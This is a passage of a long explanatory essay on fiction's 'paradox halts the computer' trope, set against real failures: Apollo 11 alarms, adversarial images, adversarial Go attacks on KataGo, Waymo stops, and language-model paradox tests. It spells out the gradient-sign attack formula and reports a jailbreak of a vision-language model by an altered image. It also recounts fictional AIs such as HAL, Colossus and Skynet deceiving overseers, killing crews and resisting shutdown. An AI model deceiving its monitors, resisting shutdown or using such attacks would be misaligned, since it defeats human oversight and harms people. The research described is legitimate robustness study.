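Belnap's logic blocks the explosion at line 4. Suppose the pump's value is "both" and the tank's value is "false", because the only report about the tank is that it is not empty. Lines 1 and 2 each have some support, and so does line 3, since half of it does. But line 4 has none, so the last step can lead from supported statements to an unsupported one, and Belnap's logic doesn't allow it. The drawback is that people use that step all the time. For example, someone who knows her keys are in the drawer or her coat, and finds that they are not in the drawer, looks in the coat.

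Belnap's logic keeps a contradiction from spreading but does not remove it. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, try to remove it. Such a system records the reasons for each belief. Suppose it has assumed that the first sensor works, and has concluded that the pump is on and therefore that the water is moving. When the second sensor shows that the pump is off, the system traces the conflict back to the assumptions that the two sensors work. It gives up one of them, say the first, and withdraws everything that depended on it, including the belief about the water. The method does not guarantee that the system gives up the right assumption, so if the second sensor was the broken one, its beliefs are now consistent but wrong.

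Arithmetic has its own version of the problem. Zero divided by zero has no definite answer, because any number multiplied by zero gives zero. Computers usually handle fractions and very large numbers in a format called floating point. Since 1985, the main standard for floating-point arithmetic has included a value called "not a number", or NaN, which the computer stores as the result and then continues. Later arithmetic that includes a NaN ordinarily gives NaN too, so the problem is still visible at the end of a long calculation. Under the standard, NaN is the only value that does not equal itself, so programmers test for it by comparing a value with itself.

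This prevents a halt, but the program can still do harm. Suppose a program opens a valve if the temperature is above 80 degrees, and a fault makes the temperature NaN. Every such comparison with NaN counts as false, so the valve stays shut. If the programmer had written "keep the valve shut if the temperature is 80 or below, and otherwise open it", the valve would open. The two instructions are equivalent for every real temperature, and the programmer probably didn't consider the difference when choosing between them.

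### Apollo 11 and the watchdog timer

On July 20, 1969, less than seven weeks after the last episode of the original *Star Trek*, the computer in Apollo 11's lunar module raised five alarms in about five minutes as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended to the Moon. The computer was overloaded. The module's rendezvous radar, which it did not need for landing, was sending the computer meaningless signals because the electrical supplies of the radar and the computer were mismatched. Counting these signals took more than a tenth of the computer's time. New rounds of the guidance calculation began before earlier ones had finished, and the computer ran out of memory for unfinished jobs.

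Its programmers had prepared for overload, though not for this cause. Each time, the software cleared the list of jobs and restarted the essential ones, such as steering and engine control, from saved points. It left out less important work, including some updates to the astronauts' display. The restarts were quick enough for the engine to keep burning and the module to stay on course.

The alarms' effect on people was arguably the greater danger. Armstrong asked what the first one meant, and the flight controllers in Houston had to decide within seconds whether to abandon the landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, let it continue on the advice of Jack Garman, a young engineer. Garman had made a handwritten list of the alarm codes after a similar alarm led to a needless abort in a rehearsal.

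The lunar module's computer was overloaded by thousands of meaningless signals a second, and it responded by dropping nonessential tasks. This is closer to "I, Mudd", in which the crew bombard the androids with nonsense, than to "The Changeling", in which Kirk confronts a machine with a contradiction.

The Apollo computer also had a defence against loops, a circuit that engineers called the Night Watchman. It was an early watchdog timer, a clock that runs separately from the program and counts down towards zero. A program keeps resetting the clock while it is working properly. If the program gets stuck and the clock runs out, the hardware restarts the computer. A two-second timer would stop a program looping over the liar paradox within two seconds, without having to detect the paradox or even the loop.

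A program can loop forever without triggering its watchdog timer if the instruction that resets the timer is inside the loop. Restarting the computer also doesn't fix the cause, so a computer that reads the same bad input each time it starts may restart again and again. But watchdog timers are cheap and need no attention, so engineers put them in equipment that nobody can easily reach, such as spacecraft.

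### Whether a halt happened, and whether it was safe

The trope's first claim, that a contradiction halts the machine, was mostly false in these decades. The Harvard machine kept switching instead of halting, and only because someone had set its dials in a circle. A loop on a home computer looked more like a halt, but a programmer had to write the loop. The best case for the claim is a relay calculator at Bell Laboratories, which constantly checked its own work and, as Berkeley describes, stopped at once if a check failed. Its designers wanted this because they preferred no answer to a wrong one.

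The second claim, that the halt is complete and safe, is even less accurate, because the safety of a halt depended on what the computer was controlling. The Bell calculator could stop safely because it only produced numbers. If the lunar module's computer had stopped permanently during the descent, the astronauts would probably have had to abort the landing and return to orbit using a backup system.

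On April 10, 1981, the countdown for the first space shuttle launch stopped because a small timing error kept the shuttle's backup computer from synchronising with its four main computers. The shuttle launched two days later. Stopping was the safe choice because the shuttle was still on the ground.

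## Stories in which the trick fails, 1968 to the 2020s

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968, and its computer faces much the same problem as Nomad did six months earlier. HAL 9000, which operates the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter, boasts that no computer of its kind has ever made a mistake. It then reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part. Nomad destroyed itself when Kirk pointed out its errors, whereas HAL kills four of the five people on board.

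Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, and make a sensible plan for shutting it down. They would cut off its higher functions without disturbing the automatic systems that run the ship, then continue the mission under the control of computers on Earth. But HAL reads their lips through the pod's window. It kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in.

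Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one. This time the machine does most of the talking. HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better and says it is afraid. *2001*, an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, calls the disconnection "almost entirely wordless" and compares it with HAL's silence during the murders.

### Two explanations of HAL

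Stanley Kubrick, who directed the film, told Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar* that HAL "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". On this account, HAL faces the same kind of evidence that Nomad faced, but attacks the witnesses instead of itself.

Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, preferred to blame HAL's orders. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* traces this explanation to early drafts of the script and to the sequel, though Clarke's 1968 novel also contains it. The fullest version is a memo by Heywood Floyd, an official in Clarke's *2010 Odyssey Two* (1982). According to the memo, HAL's purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, but the president had ordered secrecy about the mission's real target, an alien object. HAL knew about the object so that it could finish the mission if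 the crew died, but it was not allowed to tell Bowman or Poole. It invented the antenna fault as a first step towards breaking contact with the people monitoring it on Earth. The lie led to a confrontation with the crew, and Floyd guesses that HAL then saw killing them as the only way out.

This is a goal conflict, like the one that destroyed Asimov's Herbie. Herbie collapsed because every option would hurt somebody. HAL had no rule that stopped it from killing, and a secret needs keeping only while there is somebody to keep it from. So the conflicting orders didn't stop HAL, and they gave it a reason to remove the crew. (Researchers have since given real language models conflicting orders too.)

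HAL's disconnection is also reversible. In the sequel, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, replaces the missing modules, teaches HAL to speak again, and erases its memories from the point where the trouble began. In the 1968 novel, HAL regards disconnection as death because it has never slept and so doesn't know that it could wake up.

Floyd doesn't trust the repair, so he has an engineer hide a small radio-controlled blade on HAL's main power cable, with the trigger disguised as a pocket calculator. He has rehearsed the procedure a dozen times and could cut the power in a second, but he worries that a second is a very long time for a computer. He keeps the device secret from Chandra, who sympathizes with HAL. In the 1984 film, according to TV Tropes, Chandra finds the kill switch and disables it, remarking that it was easy to predict.

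Later in the film, talking to HAL does work. The crew need HAL to fire *Discovery*'s engines so that they can escape in another ship, though HAL will probably be destroyed. Chandra tells HAL the truth and offers to stay behind, and HAL thanks him and carries on. Chandra gets HAL to cooperate by removing the deception that, in Clarke's account, caused the killings.

### Machines that nobody can switch off

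In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer's designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply and a barrier of lethal radiation. This is a reasonable precaution against sabotage, since an enemy agent might reach any switch Forbin could reach, but it leaves Forbin unable to turn the computer off when he needs to.

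Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments give in too late to save a Soviet town. Two programmers later try to overload Colossus, which is the closest anyone in the film comes to the logic-paradox trope, but Colossus detects the attempt and has them shot. A plan to disarm the missiles secretly during maintenance also fails, because Colossus notices and explodes missiles in their silos as punishment. At the end, Forbin can only tell Colossus that he will never accept its rule.

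In *The Terminator* (1984), nobody tries to switch off Skynet, another military computer. A soldier from the future explains only that it came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), added a shutdown attempt. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it launches its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. An essay hosted by Rhizome, an arts organisation, gives the same order of events, in which the creators tried to destroy Skynet "and it fought back".

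The change affects what a viewer might conclude about shutdown. In the first film, Skynet starts the war because of its judgment of humanity, and an operator might have prevented it by switching Skynet off quickly. In the second, Skynet starts the war because its operators try to switch it off. Their mistake is arguably that they try only after giving it the weapons. The heroes draw a similar conclusion and destroy the research before anybody can build Skynet. But in the same film, a reprogrammed Terminator asks to be lowered into molten steel and destroyed, because its chip could restart the research and it cannot destroy itself.

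### A bomb learns to doubt

John Carpenter and Dan O'Bannon's comedy *Dark Star* (1974) subverts the trope most thoroughly. The crew of a spaceship blow up planets with bombs that can think and talk. According to Roger Ebert's review of the film, the bombs occasionally leave the bomb bay on their own and the crew have to coax them back, so talking to them has worked before. Then a bomb fails to detach from the ship 24 minutes before it is due to explode, and it refuses to disarm.

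An officer named Doolittle floats outside to reason with it. His argument is roughly this:

1. The bomb knows about the outside world only through its sensors.
2. Its sensors could be wrong.
3. The order to explode reached it through its sensors.
4. It therefore can't be sure that anyone gave the order.

With seconds left, the bomb suspends its countdown to think this over. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dark Star (film)*, it then concludes that it can be certain only of its own existence and that its sole purpose is to explode. When another crewman, Pinback, tells it to disarm, it dismisses him as false data, announces "Let there be light!" and destroys the ship.

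Doolittle's argument is too general. If the bomb has reason to doubt an order to explode, it has the same reason to doubt an order to disarm, so he undermines the crew's authority along with the original command. He doesn't make the bomb doubt its purpose, which it treats as part of itself rather than as something it learned from its sensors. He did delay the explosion, which could have helped if anyone had used the time to free the bomb from the ship.

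In "The Green Death", a *Doctor Who* story from the year before, the Doctor tries a liar paradox on BOSS, a computer that considers itself infallible. BOSS appears to struggle with it, but is evidently stalling him while it summons security guards.

Audiences still saw the trick succeed after these stories appeared. At the end of *Logan's Run* (1976), a computer that governs a sealed city interrogates a man whose truthful answers contradict what it believes. The computer breaks down, and its breakdown destroys the city.

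### Paradoxes as a joke

By the late 1980s, comedy writers could assume that viewers knew the routine. In "The Last Day", a 1989 episode of the British series *Red Dwarf*, an android called Kryten defeats another, Hudzen, by telling him that there is no silicon heaven, the afterlife that androids believe in. Hudzen cannot reconcile this with his faith and shuts down. Kryten is unharmed because he thinks he is lying.

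The animated series *Futurama* includes both a robot that breaks down in this way and one that doesn't. In an early episode, a customer orders anchovies, which are extinct, and a robot chef repeats "Does not compute" until it explodes. In a later one, the heroine, Leela, confronts a murderous robot Santa Claus who punishes the naughty. She argues that he has killed people who were good, so he is naughty himself and must be destroyed. Kirk uses nearly the same argument against Nomad. Santa replies that his head has "paradox-absorbing crumple zones". A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passenger compartment. The joke has some basis in engineering, since a designer who expects a fault can often confine the damage to one part of a system.

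In the video game *Portal 2* (2011), the character who uses the liar paradox is a machine that it could also hurt. GLaDOS, an artificial intelligence, has lost control of a vast laboratory to a dimmer AI named Wheatley. She finds an old safety poster with instructions for staff to stay calm in front of a rogue AI and shout a paradox at it. She plans to try this on Wheatley, but she has to say the sentence without thinking about it herself. She says "This sentence is false", then repeatedly tells herself not to think. Wheatley considers the question and answers "true". He is unmoved when she protests that there is no answer, but the sentence does short-circuit the simpler machines around him.

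Wheatley survives because he accepts the first answer that comes to him without checking it. The other two suggestions on the poster are "New mission: refuse this mission!" and "Does a set of all sets contain itself?" The first is a real puzzle, because obeying it requires disobeying it. The second is Russell's paradox with the crucial "not" missing, and the obvious answer is yes. The player eventually removes Wheatley by opening a portal to the Moon that sucks him into space.

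In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), robots round up the human race under the command of PAL, a phone assistant discarded by her inventor. The robots malfunction when they see the Mitchell family's pug, because they cannot decide whether it is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. Real image-recognition programs do confuse things that look alike, so the joke has a much better technical basis than the liar paradox, but the malfunction is invented. A typical program gives every label a score, and if "dog" barely beats "pig", it reports "dog" and moves on to the next picture.

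The family in the film manages to confuse the robots, but nobody persuades PAL, the villain. The daughter, Katie, tells PAL why a difficult family is worth keeping, but PAL rejects this emotional appeal and drops her from a great height. Katie survives and drops PAL's phone into a glass of water.

### What a language model found in 783 works

A handful of famous scenes can't show what science fiction is usually like. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used a language model to survey far more of it. They asked the model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it produced 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books. The model then recalled the moments of decision in each work and, in a separate analysis, tagged the reasons for the bad ones. The ten commonest tags cover 13,058 moments from 783 works:

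| Reason for a bad decision | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation (accepting harm to some for a greater total benefit) | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% |
| Poor judgment of risk | 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% |
| Lack of common sense | 3.7% |
| Lack of empathy | 0.5% |
| Emergent behaviour | 0.4% |
| Strategic advantage | 0.3% |

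If each moment received only one tag, the model attributed about 1,930 moments to misread directives and about 670 to self-preservation. Fictional machines that misunderstand or miscalculate would then be far more common than machines that try to preserve themselves. The ten shares total only 68.5%. Some of the remaining moments may involve no bad decision, since the list includes well-behaved robots.

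The ranking is a rough guide at best, because the model worked from memory and did not consult the works. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge one error. The model described Skynet's missile launch as a logical step to protect the planet, but in the film Skynet considers humans a threat to itself. A mistake like this could move a moment from "self-preservation" to "utilitarian calculation". The categories also overlap. Kubrick and Clarke gave different reasons for HAL's behaviour, so the model had no clear basis for choosing between "wrong conclusion" and "conflicting goals". The survey also does not weight moments by audience size, so an obscure novel with twenty decisions counts for more than a blockbuster with five.

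The tags also describe why machines go wrong, not how people stop them. None of the ten tags is about a paradox, and the survey didn't count machines that a paradox had halted, so it can't show whether the logic-paradox trope is common or rare.

Sermanet and colleagues also had three people judge possible answers to 51 questions based on six works, among them *2001* and *The Terminator*. When all three agreed, the machines' actual decisions in the stories matched their judgment only 21.2% of the time. In one possible answer, Skynet cuts itself off from the network, effectively shutting itself down, in case its existence endangers humanity. The raters disagreed on whether this was desirable, so the researchers left it out of the scoring.

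### Three pictures of shutdown

Between 1967 and 1991, popular science fiction showed Kirk talking a computer into destroying itself, Bowman disconnecting one by hand, Colossus defeating every attempt to stop it, and Skynet starting a nuclear war when its operators tried to shut it down. The first story suggests having a good argument as a precaution, the second suggests keeping a switch within reach, and the last two suggest not building the machine.

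This makes it hard to test any claim that science fiction taught the public what to expect. People could have learned from *Star Trek* that an AI would be easy to turn off, or from *Terminator 2* that it would be impossible. If either belief counts as evidence of fiction's influence, no survey result could count against the claim. A fair test would have to specify in advance which story should produce which belief. The same applies to the few films that a president is known to have watched.

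## Neural networks given noisy or hostile input, 2013 to 2026

An image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, always gives an answer, unlike the robots in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, which malfunction at the sight of a pug. It does the same amount of arithmetic for a pug, a traffic light or television static. It doesn't keep repeating steps until the answer makes sense, so it can't switch back and forth forever as the Harvard relays did.

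### Why a classifier always answers

The last layer gives each category a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. A pug might produce these numbers:

| Category | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
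|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.47 |
| Pig | 1.9 | 6.69 | 0.43 |
| Loaf of bread | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

The software reports "dog". It can produce an answer from any finite scores. If categories tied exactly, it would usually pick whichever comes first in its list. A fault that turned a score into "not a number" would make the probabilities invalid, but that is an arithmetic error and could happen with an ordinary picture.

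Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If "dog" scores 10 and two other labels score 5 each, "dog" comes out 98.7% likely. The result is the same for scores of −5, −10 and −10, which might mean that the picture looks like none of the three. A classifier can therefore assign a label a probability near 100% even when the input is quite unlike anything in its training data.

Engineers can add a rule that withholds any answer with a probability below, say, 80% and passes the picture to a person. The rule would catch the pug but not the picture that scored −5, −10 and −10, because the top answer for that picture still has a high probability.

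### Changing a picture on purpose

Adversarial input is input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and his colleagues showed in 2013 that image classifiers were vulnerable to it, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In some sets of photographs, people could not see any difference between the altered pictures and the originals. A picture altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data.

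The 2013 method needed a slow search for each picture. Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced it with a single formula:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture as a list of numbers, and x' is the altered one. An attacker who has a copy of the network would use the formula like this:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss, L, which is larger the further the output is from the correct label.
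2. Compute the gradient, ∇L. For each number in the picture, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that +37 becomes +1 and −0.002 becomes −1.
4. Multiply by a small amount, ε, and add the result to the picture.

Every number in the picture changes by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse. Training uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights to reduce the loss. In the paper's best-known example, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The network called the original picture a panda with 58% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99% confidence.

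A simpler case shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 add 1.0. If only the pug's "pig" score rose by 1.0, the probability of "pig" would rise from 43% to 67%.

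In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so small changes to each one can add up to a large change in the score.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically move by about 0.03 instead of 1.0. The ratio between the two effects grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with 100,000 inputs the deliberate change would move the score more than 300 times as far as random noise. A network can therefore cope well with visible static and still fail on a pattern too faint to see.

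Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on several networks. One misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The alterations, made with an ε of 0.25, were easy to see, but people could still read the digits. When a similar network was trained on both clean and altered digits, the error rate fell to 17.9%, though its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on randomly altered digits left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

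Their explanation was that neural networks, despite their complexity, behave too much like a simple weighted sum. This explanation has held up less well than the formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond as a picture changes gradually and found that they depart from straight-line behaviour more in the attacker's direction than in a random one. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also fit poorly with a purely linear account. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of about 63% to 69% across a sixteenfold range of ε. If the response were linear, stronger changes should have done considerably more damage.

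Defences have improved since then. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that correctly labelled about 74% of small pictures under a strong standard attack. An undefended network would score close to zero. They estimated that people would label about 90% correctly.

Many current systems are vision-language models, in which a network called the vision encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model processes alongside text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes the gradient through the encoder only, which takes less computation than going through the whole model. The paper leaves open how well the altered pictures would work against models of a different design, which matters because an attacker often has no copy of the target.

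In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a single altered picture could also make a vision-language model carry out many harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. This is almost the reverse of the trope, since the picture removed a restraint and left the model running.

### Blur, snow and compression

Accidental damage is much more common than sabotage. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a test that applies fifteen kinds of damage to photographs, including blur, snow and blockiness from heavy compression, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, gave every photograph a label, but it was right for only about 39% of the damaged photographs, compared with about 76% of the clean ones.

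Blur does more harm than faint static partly because it changes neighbouring pixels together, so the effects don't cancel. It also removes detail that the network may need. But nobody has chosen the damage to suit the network's weaknesses, and engineers can prepare for it by training on damaged pictures or on a wider variety of pictures. ResNet-50 made about three-quarters as many errors on this test as AlexNet, the 2012 network used as the test's baseline. By 2023, the best general-purpose vision networks made less than a third as many errors as AlexNet.

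Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language models, using benchmarks such as *VLM-RobustBench* (2026). Because these models answer in sentences, they can reply that a picture is too blurred to make out, which a plain classifier can't do. That would be a sensible response to noise, but a learned one rather than a breakdown. The model might instead describe something that isn't in the picture.

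### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs are more like the reasoning computers in *Star Trek* than classifiers are, because they look ahead before they act, while a classifier makes one quick guess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human player, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. It then searches through possible continuations, and the number of positions it visits for each move measures how much computation goes into that move.

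Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to its weights. During games, it could make only legal moves.

Its first successful attack came closer than any other in this research to making the machine stop. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The attacker left a few stones scattered in territory that KataGo had effectively won, and KataGo, playing without any search, passed too early. The attacker then passed too and won on points, because the computer rules they were using didn't count territory with stray stones in it. This worked in 99.9% of games. KataGo was still working, since passing is a legal move and the program was ready for another game. The researchers then added a rule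 against passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

When they trained a new attacker against the version with this rule, it found something harder to fix. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring and doesn't take them. Extra search helped only a little:

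| Positions KataGo visited per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each. At ten million positions, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is not a good Go player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. One person can therefore defeat a superhuman machine by exploiting a flaw in its judgment, which is closer to Kirk's achievement than anything else here. Unlike the computers Kirk defeats, KataGo kept choosing moves throughout the games it lost. Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance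 of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung wildly first.

### Three defences and the newest results

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The improved program beat the original attacker easily. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, in case the old design was the cause. They trained new attackers against each:

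| Defence | Positions visited per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because more search makes a program harder to beat. The 65% in the top row falls to 27% when the program visits 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the program trained over nine rounds won only 4% when that program visited 4,096 positions. A different attacker still won 42% at 65,536. The defences made attacks take more resources, but none made them impractical. A defender usually learned to beat the attackers it had met, but then lost to a slightly different ring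 that a person would handle just as easily.

Another attack, which used no ring, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The recapture in KataGo's calculations was illegal, because Go prevents endless games by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier board position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu called this a blind spot only two or three moves deep. He explained that the rule hardly ever affects which move is right, and the network had not learned that it could matter.

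A later design looks better, though the evidence is limited. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut an attacking program's success rate from 70% to 24%. The result covers only that attacker, and the earlier defences also did well until somebody trained a new attacker against them. No known later study has attacked the networks that KataGo uses in 2026.

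In an official match against KataGo that year, Shin Jinseo, the world's best professional, received two extra stones and a time advantage, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He won 2–1, apparently without using any of these tricks, so the match gives some idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. By contrast, the researcher who knew about the ring had been able to give KataGo nine stones. A system's usual strength is a poor guide to how it will handle an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

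When classifiers and Go programs fail, they keep running and give wrong outputs, rather than halting as the trope's machines do when given a contradiction. This matters for safety because operators would notice a frozen system, but a wrong label with 97% confidence looks the same as a correct one. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning gave no useful warning until the game was lost.

### Cars that stopped

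The best real evidence for the trope comes from driverless taxis in San Francisco. In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel found that placing a traffic cone on a taxi's bonnet disabled it until somebody removed the cone. KQED, a local public broadcaster, described two masked people running up to a car with a cone. The car's orange lights began to flash, and it stayed where it was. Fortune (2023) reported that the group encouraged others to try this, after checking that the car was empty, and complained that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. A taxi disabled by a cone could also block these vehicles.

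A designed fallback stopped the car, although the incident resembles the trope in that a simple, absurd input defeated an expensive machine. Hackaday's *Coning cars for fun and non profit* (2023) describes the cone as obstructing the sensors and the car as failing safe. Engineers plan for a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill, that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip normally. The computer was still running, as the flashing lights suggest, and was following an instruction that somebody had written for situations in which the car could not rely on what it sensed. Without that instruction, the car might have driven off with the cone on its bonnet.

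The trope's second claim, that the halt is complete and safe, was tested on a much larger scale on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Some cars run by Waymo, the city's largest driverless taxi company, stopped abruptly at the dark lights. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Some of the stopped taxis were blocking other taxis, according to a note by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.

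Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many sent requests at once that replies were slow. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks. After an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped taxis could hold up emergency crews.

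So a precaution that was sensible for one car became a hazard when many cars took it at once. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This also stopped the cars, but much more safely, because the company chose where. Waymo then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce needless stops, but it also means relying more often on the car's software to decide when to cross.

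### Cars that did not stop

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets. Waymo had already halted freeway trips in California once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

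Similar incidents had happened in May. In one, Elliot Slade was riding along Route 101 when his taxi reached a construction zone. The car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", he told ABC7 in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The police followed it.

A single cone on the bonnet had immobilised a car in 2023, but by Slade's account a line of cones across the road did not stop his. Neither incident has a full technical explanation. The likely difference is that the cone on the bonnet interfered with the sensors, which the software could detect as a fault, whereas cones on a road are part of the scene it has to interpret. If the software wrongly classifies the lane as open, it detects no fault, and a fallback that waits for one will not start.

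Engineers could add a separate check, such as a live map of road closures or a rule that hitting a cone always ends the trip. They would also have to decide where the car should stop. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops inside a construction zone may block workers and machinery. To stop safely, the car would often have to keep driving to the hard shoulder or an exit, and read the road correctly on the way.

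## Language models given paradoxes, conflicting orders and emotional appeals

The San Francisco taxis stopped because engineers had written a rule for stopping. Nobody writes such a rule for the liar paradox, so a chatbot replies to it. If someone types "This sentence is false. Is it true?", the model receives about nine tokens and generates a reply one token at a time, as it would for any other text. The reply is usually a short explanation of why neither answer works, because the model learned from text that contains many such explanations.

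A language model can reply without determining whether the sentence is true. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each as the first word of its reply. It can produce this even split as easily as any other set of numbers, whereas the relay in the Harvard machine rattled because it had no position halfway between open and closed. The software then picks one of the words at random. The answer may be bad, but it takes no longer to produce than a good one.

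Like an image classifier, a language model can't get stuck partway through the step that produces each token, but the number of tokens has no natural limit. Given a paradox, the model could keep writing "if it is true, it is false" and then "if it is false, it is true." The token that ends a reply becomes likely once the text reads like a finished answer.

### Seeing paradoxes that are not there

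In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) tested four publicly downloadable models, with between 8 and 70 billion weights, on puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle had four to six statements about which of the others were true, and the model had to decide whether one of them was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent set. When the statements were inconsistent, as in the liar paradox, the models recognised this 64% of the time. At most 4% of the 3,286 replies reached the 4,096-token limit.

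The more interesting mistake was the opposite one. When the statements were circular but could be consistent, the models still called them inconsistent 43% of the time. Bae gives this example of a puzzle with one solution:

1. A says that B is true.
2. B says that C is false.
3. C says that A is false and B is true.

Following the references from A to B to C and back to A never reaches a firm starting point, but the values can still be worked out. A and B must have the same value, so C, the statement that A is false and B is true, must be false. That makes B true, and therefore A too.

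Bae then replaced just enough of the references with fixed values to break the circle, leaving the solution unchanged. On the puzzles with a single solution, accuracy rose from 32% to 72%. Another version expressed the same conditions as formulas that did not mention truth. Accuracy was even lower on these, at 18%, but the models seldom called the conditions inconsistent. They seem to have learned that circular statements about truth are usually paradoxes, though the effect was just as strong when the puzzles described switches that were on or off.

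These models are small or fairly old, and the best systems of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. In January 2024, *I am a Strange Dataset* reported that every model tested scored close to chance on sentences that refer to themselves, such as "This sentence has five words". Models have improved at this since then.

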